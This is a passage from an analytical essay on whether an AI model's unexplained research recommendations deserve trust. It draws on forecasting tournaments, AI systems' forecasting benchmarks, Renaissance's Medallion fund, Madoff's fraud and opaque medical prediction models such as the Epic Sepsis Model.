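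Even very good forecasters do badly on some questions, so a single result is a poor basis for judging them. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events happened in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer was yes. The trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

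The tournament is an example of trust by record, because it scored forecasters on their probabilities and not their reasons. The project's official forecasts were even further removed from anyone's reasoning. An algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1, so the final number might not match the opinion of any contributor. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit the tuning of these algorithms as one reason the project beat a simple average of the crowd.

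Forecasters still discussed their reasoning within their teams, where they shared news articles and criticised each other's thinking. Those who commented more tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was modest, at around 0.2. An intelligence analyst could have relied on the project's numbers without reading any of this discussion. But the discussion was part of the process that produced the record, so the record doesn't show that forecasters would do as well if they couldn't explain their reasoning to each other.

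A good-looking forecasting record can rest on little evidence. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published by Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compares the superforecasters with Polymarket, a prediction market, on 16 US races. If the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better). They favoured different candidates only in Iowa, but the superforecasters were more confident than the market in the Democrats who won Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. One sound judgment about the national mood could explain all three, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

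### Longer horizons

The longest question in the Good Judgment Project's first two years stayed open for 418 days. Many research projects take longer than that just to finish, so the tournament can't show whether forecasting skill holds over the periods that matter most for those projects.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* offers some broader evidence of calibration. It describes an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas. Good calibration on average would therefore give little assurance to someone who needed a forecast in one of those areas.

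There is much less evidence about forecasts made decades ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts that could show how accurately people predict events ten or more years away. He found little to learn from, because old forecasts were often too vague to score and seldom came with probabilities. Hardly anyone therefore has a long-range record that would justify trusting them, though long-range forecasting may still be possible.

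In one of the few direct checks of long-range forecasts, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, which are easier to forecast than most. Research is harder to forecast, since a single new method can change what is worth doing within months.

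A good record in one subject may also fail to carry over to another, even for forecasts over a much shorter period. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters had the best record on geopolitical events, but they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. A laboratory that used superforecasters, despite their excellent record, to choose among AI projects in early 2025 could have done worse than by asking its own staff.

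### AI systems against expert forecasters

AI systems can build up a record much faster than people because they can answer thousands of questions. But their records can also mislead in a new way. When researchers test a model on events that have already happened, it may have seen the answers in its training data or may find them while searching the web. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis of forecasting tournaments, gives this as a reason to doubt several papers' claims that models beat superforecasters. Testing a model on choosing among research projects from ten years ago would have the same problem, since later papers would contain many hints about which ones worked.

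*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids the problem by using only questions that nobody can answer yet. When the benchmark began, superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best AI model 0.122, according to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026). By October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 on an updated version of the benchmark, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, described the superforecasters' remaining lead as modest.

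The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. On questions taken from prediction platforms, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no named system had done before.

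"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", because a small sample can hide a real difference. The human forecasts came from only 39 superforecasters, who each made one set in July 2024. The institute statistically adjusts for the two years since then, but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment complained that these people had worked largely alone with little updating, although teamwork and updating are central to how superforecasters operate. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its own project's experiments support the complaint about teamwork.

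Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. For each prediction-market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examined the question using 423,396 resolved forecasts. A forecaster who copied the price every time would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points more than a forecaster who copied the price would, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points more.

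Dominus then asked how many of 527 entries had beaten the price by more than luck would explain. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, passed an ordinary significance test. But about two would be expected to pass by luck alone, and neither passed after a correction for the number of tests. Another 442 entries did significantly worse than the price.

Dominus argues that the two leaders deserve more credit than this suggests, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That seems right for the superforecasters, who earned their reputation in earlier tournaments. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard. Much of the data in Dominus's test must already have counted towards that ranking. A chooser picked for its results needs to be tested on new questions before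 its record can count as that of a chooser named in advance.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, builds such a step into its tournaments. It ranks AI forecasting bots on one set of questions, forms a team from the ten best, and compares that team with ten professional human forecasters on a separate set. For yes-or-no questions that turn out "yes", the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

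so a negative average means that the professionals did better. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which cover 99 shared questions from early 2026, the bots' average was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier it had been −20.03, which means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* an average gap of −0.26, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together, though in the spring they had taken nine of the top ten. Adding more bots lowered the team's score, to −12.08 for a team of all 274. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate competition,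 the Metaculus Cup, in late August.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions whose answers are known within a few months. A year earlier, De Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. The AI systems' record is the strongest example so far of one that deserves some trust without anyone examining the system's reasons. It covers hundreds of questions that were set in advance and that human experts also answered.

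### From forecasts to research choices

A laboratory could copy much of this by asking its model for probabilities instead of a ranking, recording them before work starts, and scoring the staff's forecasts on the same projects. For the revived training method, the model's 70% and the staff's 10% would then both be scored against the result.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as the result. Forecasting questions come with written rules for settling them, but Metaculus still had to throw out 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. "Will the revived method work?" is much vaguer than any of those. It could mean beating the current method on a benchmark, still beating it at full scale, or having been a better use of the compute than the other nine projects. The laboratory would have to choose a meaning beforehand, and the easiest one to score may not be the one it cares about.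 Many results would also take far longer to arrive than the 102 days of a typical Good Judgment question.

A model that recommends projects influences which ones are tried, and better question-writing can't remove this difference from forecasting. The volunteers who forecast Berlusconi's resignation had no influence over it, and everyone learned the answer whatever they had predicted. Rejected projects leave no results to score. The laboratory may also assign its best engineers to the revived method because the model rated it highly. If the project then succeeds, the success counts toward the model's record even though the engineers deserve some of the credit.

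A research recommendation is therefore closer to a conditional forecast, such as how likely a good result would be if the laboratory funded a given project. The first remaining challenge listed in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) is whether AI systems can make conditional forecasts. Their success on ordinary questions is encouraging but doesn't establish that they can.

Having the model forecast the results of projects that other groups have already decided to run would avoid part of the problem. The forecasts can't influence those results if nobody involved sees them, and a large field might supply enough projects to reach 195 in a year or two. But somebody would have thought each of these projects worth running. The revived method has no such backing, so the model could build an excellent record this way without being tested on a similar choice.

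## What do trading funds that cannot explain their signals show?

A trading fund acts on its own choices, and market prices soon show whether they made money. This avoids the problem of a forecaster whose record covers only projects that other people had already chosen. The most striking case is Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982. Medallion has made extraordinary profits for decades, partly from patterns its own researchers couldn't explain.

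### Medallion's record

Renaissance's Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* made these figures public. Renaissance charges fees of 5% of assets and up to 44% of profits. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the average return after fees was 39%, with one losing year.

Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to explain these returns and couldn't. Whyte (2020) describes his calculations in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*. At Medallion's returns before fees, $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have become almost $399 million by the end of 2018. In the US stock market it would have become $1,910. Even an investor who knew each month whether shares or Treasury bills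 would do better would have ended with $331,288. Cornell also tested whether Medallion was being paid for taking some familiar kind of risk, but found no convincing explanation there.

Renaissance pays out Medallion's profits and keeps the fund at about $10 billion, so nobody turned $100 into $399 million. The unbroken run of winning years is also less remarkable than it sounds. If ordinary funds each have a three-in-four chance of making money in any year, about one in 7,500 would make money 31 years in a row by luck. The size of Medallion's gains is much harder to explain by luck.

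Other people Whyte interviewed were less puzzled. A hedge fund consultant thought Cornell should have compared Medallion with high-speed trading firms rather than ordinary investment funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke University pointed to low trading costs, staff who stay and keep the firm's secrets, and a refusal to take on too much money. Zuckerman added cheap borrowing. These points help explain how Medallion turned a small advantage into a fortune, but not why its predictions were right often enough to give it that advantage.

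### An edge of less than one percentage point

Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that the firm's Medallion fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. Nobody outside the firm can confirm the exact figure, but Peter Brown, who ran the firm with Mercer, told a US Senate hearing in 2014 that the model's predictions were "profitable only slightly more often than not". His testimony, reproduced in Sileret's *Renaissance Technologies* (2020), a collection of statements by the firm's staff, suggests that the edge was about that small.

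Suppose a fund makes independent bets that each win or lose $1, and it wins 50.75% of them. Its average profit before costs is 1.5 cents a bet.

| Number of bets | Average profit | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50 | $10 | 40% |
| 10,000 | $150 | $100 | 7% |
| 100,000 | $1,500 | $316 | 1 in a million |

Expected profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The edge is very hard to detect over 100 bets, but over 100,000 a profit is almost certain.

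The number of bets a fund makes also determines how quickly it can detect its edge. Detecting a 60% hit rate took 195 choices, but detecting one of 50.75% with the same test takes about 35,000. At the Senate hearing, Senator Carl Levin said one group of Renaissance's accounts made about 300,000 transactions a day. These weren't all separate bets, since a firm may split one purchase into many orders. But if only one in a hundred was a separate bet, the fund would place 35,000 bets in 12 trading days and know the results soon after it closed the positions.

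A laboratory that started 50 projects a year would need 700 years to detect such a small edge, and would gain only one extra success every two or three years from it. So a track record in choosing research is useful only if the chooser is far better than chance. Even a ten-point advantage would take this laboratory about four years to detect.

### Signals that made no sense

Traders call a pattern that helps to predict a price a *signal*. Brown gave the example of cloud cover in a talk quoted in Fin24's *Meet the scientists who makes the world's most money* (2016). When it is cloudy in Paris, the French stock market is slightly less likely to rise. This signal didn't make a lot of money, because it was right only slightly more than half the time. Brown said that if a strong signal made obvious sense, other traders would have traded on it until it disappeared long ago. Renaissance therefore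 looked for large numbers of weak signals.

By 1997, Simons's team couldn't fully understand more than half of the signals it was finding, according to Zuckerman's book, as quoted in A Wealth of Common Sense's *Non-Intuitive Lessons From the Man Who Solved the Market*. Simons had decided that it didn't matter why a trade worked. Robert Frey, also of Renaissance, described the firm's approach differently, telling the Financial Times that a pattern "can't just be statistically valid" and that people also had to use reason to weed out coincidences.

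RealClearMarkets' *God and Renaissance Technologies' Black Box* reports the view of Sebastian Mallaby, who had interviewed people from Renaissance for a history of hedge funds. He said the firm would trade on a signal without an intuitive explanation but was more comfortable with one, because an explanation reduced the danger of mistaking noise for a pattern. Renaissance's Robert Mercer had told him that if somebody claimed that the phases of Venus influenced markets, "we would want a lot of evidence". Mercer had also said that the signals the firm had traded without interruption for fifteen years made no sense, because if they had, someone else would have found them.

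On this account, a signal without an explanation needed more evidence. Suppose researchers give a signal with a plausible story behind it a 1 in 5 chance of being real, and the Venus signal a 1 in 10,000 chance. To become 90% confident in the plausible signal, they need results that are 36 times as likely if it is real as if it is a coincidence. For Venus, the results have to be about 90,000 times as likely. Because the evidence from independent trades multiplies, Venus needs only about three times as many trades to reach that level. If a real signal is right 50.75% of the time, the plausible one needs roughly 32,000 trades and Venus about 101,000.

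A fund that trades all day can make that many trades. For a laboratory's model with a 60% hit rate, the corresponding numbers would be about 180 and 570 choices, both too many for a laboratory that runs one large project a year.

A signal also had to be worth trading. Renaissance ran Medallion on a single model, so its researchers could add a candidate signal and see at once whether the expected gains exceeded the costs. Simons said they also had to ask whether an idea was new or already in the system, and then decide how much weight to give it. Zuckerman reports that the firm often put only a little money behind a baffling signal at first, while researchers looked for an explanation, which they frequently found. How much evidence the firm required isn't public.

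The researchers did understand much of what they were trading on. Nick Patterson, who worked at Renaissance until 2001, said its most important statistical tool was simple regression with one variable. All the staff could read the trading system's code, so any of them could have seen that the Paris signal used cloud cover, checked the weather data and looked for a mistake, even without knowing why clouds mattered. A laboratory whose model ranks a revived training method first may not even know what the model is responding to, so Medallion gives weaker support for following such a model than the phrase "black box" suggests.

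### August 2007

The table assumed that the bets were independent. If the 100,000 bets had a correlation of 0.001 with one another, they would carry as much information as about 990 independent ones, and the chance of an overall loss would rise from one in a million to about one in three. Funds like Medallion work hard to keep such correlations low. They buy some shares and *sell short* others, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market roughly cancel out. But if many funds own the same shares and have sold the same others short, their trading can make the bets fail together.

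This is probably what happened in August 2007, when some of the most successful funds reported record losses within days. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large portfolios had to be sold quickly, perhaps because of unrelated losses on mortgages. The sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and buying back borrowed shares raised the prices of shares those funds had bet against. The funds lost money and had to cut their own positions, which caused further losses.

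Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's books, so they built imitation portfolios from five well-known ways of picking shares and followed them through about 805 million recorded trades. The selling seems to have begun quietly in July. A short burst followed on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 am, and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening of the market until about 1 pm. The steepest losses came on 8 and 9 August, when traders who normally buy during such a sell-off seem to have withdrawn. On Friday 10 August prices reversed, and the imitation portfolios recovered nearly everything they had lost that week. Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative because all their evidence is indirect.

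Real funds couldn't necessarily hold their positions until Friday. Khandani and Lo give the example of a manager who had invested eight dollars in one of these portfolios for every dollar of capital. A fall of about 3% between 1 and 7 August would have cost 24% of the capital. The manager would probably have had to sell, and would then have missed much of the recovery. By 8 August a fund at Highbridge Capital Management was down 18% for the month. Tykhe Capital's largest fund lost about 20%, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week. The Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, which Renaissance runs for outside clients, was down 8.7%. Burton reported in *Renaissance Technologies Hedge Fund Declines 8.7% in August* that Simons had told investors the fund was caught in a "large wave of de-leveraging".

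Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, within days. Fin24 reports that its managers were about to give in when the market rebounded, and that they learned not to meddle with the models. Brown gives a different account in an interview excerpted in Kris's *Notes from RenTec CEO Peter Brown on the GS Podcast*. He says Simons was frightened and wanted to cut positions sharply, and that Mercer and the head of risk control either agreed or didn't object. Brown argued for holding the positions or even adding to them, because the model was predicting larger gains than he had ever seen. He was outvoted three to one, and the firm kept cutting, though more slowly than it would have without him. Prices then recovered, and Medallion ended the year up 85.9%.

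If Brown is right, the managers partly overrode their best model in its worst week, so the episode is poor evidence that people should always follow one. Brown also had a reason besides the model's past success to expect a recovery. He thought other funds were dumping shares like those Medallion held and driving prices to absurd levels. If something had permanently stopped the model's signals from working, its predictions might have looked just as attractive. He concluded that a fund should keep enough money in reserve to last through such a period.

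Brown had learned earlier not to trust a model too easily. In March 2000 the head of risk control told him he was worried about the size of Medallion's holdings of internet shares. Brown told him not to worry, because the computer knew what it was doing. The fund then lost heavily three days in a row, and Brown went to Simons, admitted he had failed to appreciate the risk and offered to resign. Simons kept him, saying the experience had made him more valuable. Brown says the firm still almost never interferes with its trading systems, but on rare occasions it cuts back because the model doesn't properly account for what is happening in the world.

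Medallion's monthly returns do not show how close the fund came to disaster in August 2007. The fund could lose a fifth of its value and recover it so quickly that the month looked ordinary. Bloomberg Businessweek found only three losing months in the decade to 2010, each with a loss of less than 1%.

### The same firm's other funds in 2020

Renaissance's outside clients can't invest in its Medallion fund. In 2020, Medallion gained 76%, while three funds open to those clients lost money, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results*. The Institutional Equities Fund lost 19%, the Institutional Diversified Alpha fund 32% and the Institutional Diversified Global Equities fund 31%. Clients asked for at least $5 billion back over the following months.

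The firm said its outside funds had too little protection against falling prices when the pandemic struck in March, and too much when shares recovered between April and June, because the models had "overcompensated". In a September letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020), it told clients that funds relying on models "trained on historical data" would naturally perform abnormally in an abnormal year. By December it was instead admitting that the results were worse than past performance had made likely, but said a stretch this bad was "not shocking" in such a long record.

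Which explanation is right matters to a client deciding whether to stay. If the models failed because 2020 was unlike the years in their data, their earlier record was a poor guide to how they would do in the next unusual year. If the funds merely had a bad run, the record was still useful evidence and leaving could have been a mistake. Both explanations may be partly true, but a client couldn't tell from the returns alone how much each contributed. Not every such fund was in trouble. D.E. Shaw's main fund was up about 15% by the end of October, while computer-driven funds as a group had lost about 1%.

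Six years later, the outside funds are doing well. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that by the end of October 2026 the Institutional Equities Fund had gained 12.3% for the year and Diversified Alpha 22.4%. Many computer-driven funds lost about 1% that October. This is good for the clients who stayed, but one good year is weak evidence of how the models would perform in another year like 2020.

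Medallion's record was never good evidence about the other funds. Medallion replaces its holdings dozens of times a year, while the Institutional Equities Fund keeps its positions for months or longer, as Bloomberg reported in 2007. When that fund opened, Simons said it could in theory manage $100 billion, about ten times Medallion's present size. The funds shared the firm's name and much of its expertise, but they made different kinds of choices, and the slower fund had far fewer results to learn from. A laboratory would run a similar risk if it trusted a model with a year-long project because the model had been excellent at picking week-long experiments.

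### Madoff's invented record

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, also reported a superb record that outsiders struggled to explain. Statements from his investment business showed clients earning around 10% a year, with almost no bad months. In December 2008 he confessed that the business was a fraud. The roughly $65 billion on the statements didn't exist, and he had been paying withdrawals with other clients' deposits.

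Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a Boston investment firm, had worked this out years earlier, after his employer asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's returns. Madoff said he bought large American shares, bought *put options*, which limit the loss if prices fall, and sold *call options*, which bring in money but give up the gain if prices rise beyond a certain point. Such a portfolio still rises and falls with the market between those two limits, so it should lose money in many of the months when shares fall. Madoff's reported returns hardly moved with the market. In a 2005 memo to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Markopolos counted only seven losing months in 174. He also calculated that the exchange didn't have enough of the relevant options to protect the sums Madoff seemed to be managing.

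Markopolos could do this because Madoff had described a method. If Madoff had said only that his computer found patterns nobody understood, Markopolos would have had nothing to compare with the returns. Fraud is therefore harder to expose when the people making the choices don't explain them, and unusually smooth returns may not reveal it. Madoff reported losses in 4% of months, and Medallion had them in 2.5% of months in its best decade, so anyone who rejected Madoff just because his returns were too smooth would have had to reject Medallion as well.

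Medallion's results have better support. Banks executed its trades, and the Senate committee that examined them was trying to show that Renaissance had avoided more than $6 billion in tax, which presupposes very large profits. Unlike a fraud such as Madoff's, Medallion also does not depend on new clients' money. Renaissance stopped accepting it in 1993, removed the last outside investors in 2005 and regularly pays out profits.

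Madoff's clients had nothing comparable, because his own firm held their assets, reported the trades and produced the statements. The Commission's inspector general later found that its staff had never properly checked with an independent party whether the trades had taken place. One such check would have been stronger evidence than another ten years of excellent statements. A laboratory can check an AI model independently by having someone other than the developer record every pick before the work starts, and having people with no stake in the model judge the outcomes. This matters even if the developer is honest, because it is easy to forget the picks that failed.

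### Why Renaissance could follow its models

Medallion holds thousands of positions at a time, so no single mistake matters much. Elwyn Berlekamp, who helped rebuild its trading system around 1990, argued that a couple of errors can ruin a fund that trades rarely, whereas one that trades constantly needs only a slight edge. Medallion's researchers also get results quickly, so they can compare each day's trades and profits with what the system was supposed to produce and find a fault before it loses much money.

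Renaissance limits the fund's size because large trades move prices against it. A signal that works when trading $10 million may fail at $1 billion, so even a genuine record holds only up to a certain scale. The staff also put a quarter of their pay into Medallion and leave it there for four years, which gives them a strong reason to look for faults in the models but doesn't guarantee they will find them.

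The firm also sought protection against unforeseen failures. For part of its trading, Renaissance used *barrier options*, contracts with banks that limited its losses to the premium it paid. Brown told the senators that many financial institutions had failed because they trusted their models too much, according to Accounting Today's *Renaissance Avoided More Than $6 Billion Tax, Senators Say*. The limit on losses was valuable to a fund that borrowed several times its capital to trade on patterns it didn't fully understand, though the contracts also let the firm borrow more, and the senators suspected that their real attraction was lower tax.

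A laboratory that spends its year's compute on one project has hardly any of this protection. It has a single large position, waits months for a result, and has no bank to cover the loss if the project fails. Renaissance didn't choose its research by following a model. When Brown and Mercer took over its share-trading group in the 1990s, the group was losing money, and they took four years to get their system working. The group's record at that point would have been a reason to close it, but Simons kept paying for the work, and by 2016 the group was earning most of Medallion's profits.

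## What do medical tools adopted without a known mechanism show?

Doctors also rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. They can't test a treatment thousands of times a day, as Medallion's researchers could test a signal, and a mistake may kill a patient. Medical researchers have still found ways to show that a treatment works before anyone knows how.

In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London defended opaque AI systems in medicine by pointing out that doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. London contrasts this with structural engineering, where people understand the relevant causes well enough to calculate what load a bridge will bear, so it makes sense to ask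 an engineer for an explanation. In medicine, knowledge of causes is patchy, and an explanation may be less reliable than the treatment it is meant to support.

Drug development gives some idea of how unreliable plausible theories about treatments are. Researchers usually have a theory of why each drug would work, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there. Some plausible theories have done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking out as much as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Researchers also had to stop a trial of high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, because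 more of those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it, more patients will get the wrong diagnosis. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for these errors.

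### What a controlled trial adds

London's case relies on controlled trials, which are much stronger evidence than a history of use. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers choose at random which patients get a treatment. This makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure, so a large difference in their outcomes is probably due to the treatment.

Surgeons had long used radical mastectomy and could have pointed to many patients who survived it, but they couldn't see how the same patients would have done with less surgery. Aspirin's early reputation also rested on experience, since doctors were prescribing it decades before the first modern randomised trials. Experience was a better guide to aspirin because it is easier to notice that headaches repeatedly go away within the hour than to tell whether an operation prevents a cancer from returning years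 later.

A laboratory's record of its model's past picks is closer to the surgeon's experience than to a trial. It shows how the projects the model picked turned out, but usually not what would have happened if the laboratory had followed its staff instead. A research foundation could get better evidence by tossing a coin whenever its model and its expert panel recommend different proposals. If nobody running the projects knew whether the model or the panel had picked them, a lasting difference in hit rates would be due to how the projects were chosen. Telling a 60% hit rate from a 50% one takes about 390 projects from each. At 200 grants a year, the foundation would need about four years to fund that many, even if the model and the panel disagreed about every grant, and it would then have to wait for the results.

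London's comparison tends to hide a difference between a drug and a model that makes choices. Every patient in a lithium trial gets the same substance, which is also what the next patient will get. A trial of a model tests the policy of following its advice, and the next piece of advice may be unlike any before it. The revived training method that the laboratory's model ranks first is therefore less like lithium than like an untried drug recommended by a doctor with a good record.

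London himself sets strict conditions for using opaque systems. He wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks on which researchers have tested it with data from several settings. Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure something patients care about, and hospitals should keep checking its accuracy afterwards. Few of those who choose research projects could meet these conditions.

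### Formulas and clinicians

London also argues that doctors are less transparent than they seem. When they decide how a patient's age or other illnesses should change a treatment, they often can't say exactly what they relied on, and equally qualified colleagues might decide differently. If so, a hospital that rejects an opaque model may be choosing another opaque source of advice, and it should compare their accuracy.

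Psychologists have compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject. Both methods start from facts about a patient, such as test results and life history, but the clinician weighs them by judgment while the formula combines them in a fixed way. The main meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies, and formulas did worse than clinicians in only eight. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

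The formulas' average advantage of 10% is modest, but the details weaken the case for trusting experienced judgment by default. According to teaching notes from the University of Minnesota, clinicians' training and experience made no measurable difference to how they compared with the formulas. The formulas' lead was larger when the clinicians had interviewed the patient. In the eight studies where clinicians did better, the only consistent feature was that the clinicians had more information than the formula did.

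Going by those eight studies, a laboratory's senior researchers have a good reason to overrule the model's pick if they know something missing from its data, for example that the only engineer who understands the old method has just resigned. If they have the same facts as the model but weigh them differently, their seniority is a weak reason to think they are right. It is uncertain how far this applies to research. The studies covered outcomes that recur, such as whether patients relapse, and a formula fitted to hundreds of similar cases may be of little use for a project unlike any other.

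### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers built several models to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, which could help hospitals decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home. One model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The most accurate model was a neural network, which is hard for people to interpret. Verma and Gill (2021), in slides about the work, give its AUC as 0.86, against 0.77 for the much simpler logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

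The researchers found the asthma pattern because they had also trained a system that produced readable rules. They realised the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, decided the network was too risky to use, and chose logistic regression instead.

More testing of the usual kind wouldn't have helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die. Among those with asthma, 5% die if they get intensive care and 15% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records gives asthma patients a 5% risk, half that of ordinary patients. When researchers test it on next year's patients, whom doctors have treated in the same way, 5% of those with asthma die again, so the model passes. If the hospital then relies on it to send asthma patients home, 15% of them will die, which is 100 extra deaths for every 1,000 sent home.

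In this example the model correctly estimates

P(death | asthma, usual care),

but the hospital needs

P(death | asthma, treated at home).

The hospital can't work out the second figure from patients who got the usual care, however many it studies. The model's record would start to look bad only after the hospital had acted on it and patients had died.

Research outcomes also depend on who does the work. Suppose that in the past only outstanding researchers got permission to revive abandoned methods, and that most of these projects succeeded. A model trained on the results could learn that reviving an old method is likely to succeed. It would predict well as long as laboratories kept giving such projects to their best people. If a laboratory then gave one to a junior team because the model rated it safe, it would be making the hospital's mistake.

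London replies that the pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die given the care hospitals were already providing, so it wasn't biased or wrong at the task it was trained for. A hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more care than that. But nobody had validated it for deciding who can safely go without intensive care, which is a different task. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, makes a similar point in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), saying that the model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. London adds that readable rules can mislead too, because people tend to treat a pattern they understand as a cause they can act on.

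He is right that the model should have been validated for the decision it would guide. But somebody first has to notice that the model was tested on a different task from the intended one. The researchers noticed because they could read a rule. A trial would also have revealed the danger, but only by sending patients with asthma home.

Having one readable model was only a partial safeguard, however. Years later, Caruana's team applied a newer type of readable model to pneumonia data, and it also predicted lower risk for people with a history of chest pain or heart disease, probably because they too get help quickly. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the neural network had probably learned these patterns as well, but nobody knew because the rule-based system hadn't produced rules about them. The network would still have been dangerous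 to use if the researchers had corrected it only for asthma.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Unlike the pneumonia network, which was never used on patients, the Epic Sepsis Model was used in hundreds of US hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released the model in 2018. It recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes and could alert staff. In its documentation, Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

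Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked these figures at the University of Michigan's hospital. An *external validation* tests a tool on cases from a place or time not used to build it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, of whom 2,552 developed sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it caught, was 33%. It raised alerts during 18% of all stays, and about 12% of those alerts were correct. It identified only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors hadn't already treated promptly with antibiotics.

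In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between Epic's accuracy figures and his team's to differences in how they defined and timed sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from hospitals' billing codes, which vary from place to place, and dated its start from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh's team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened.

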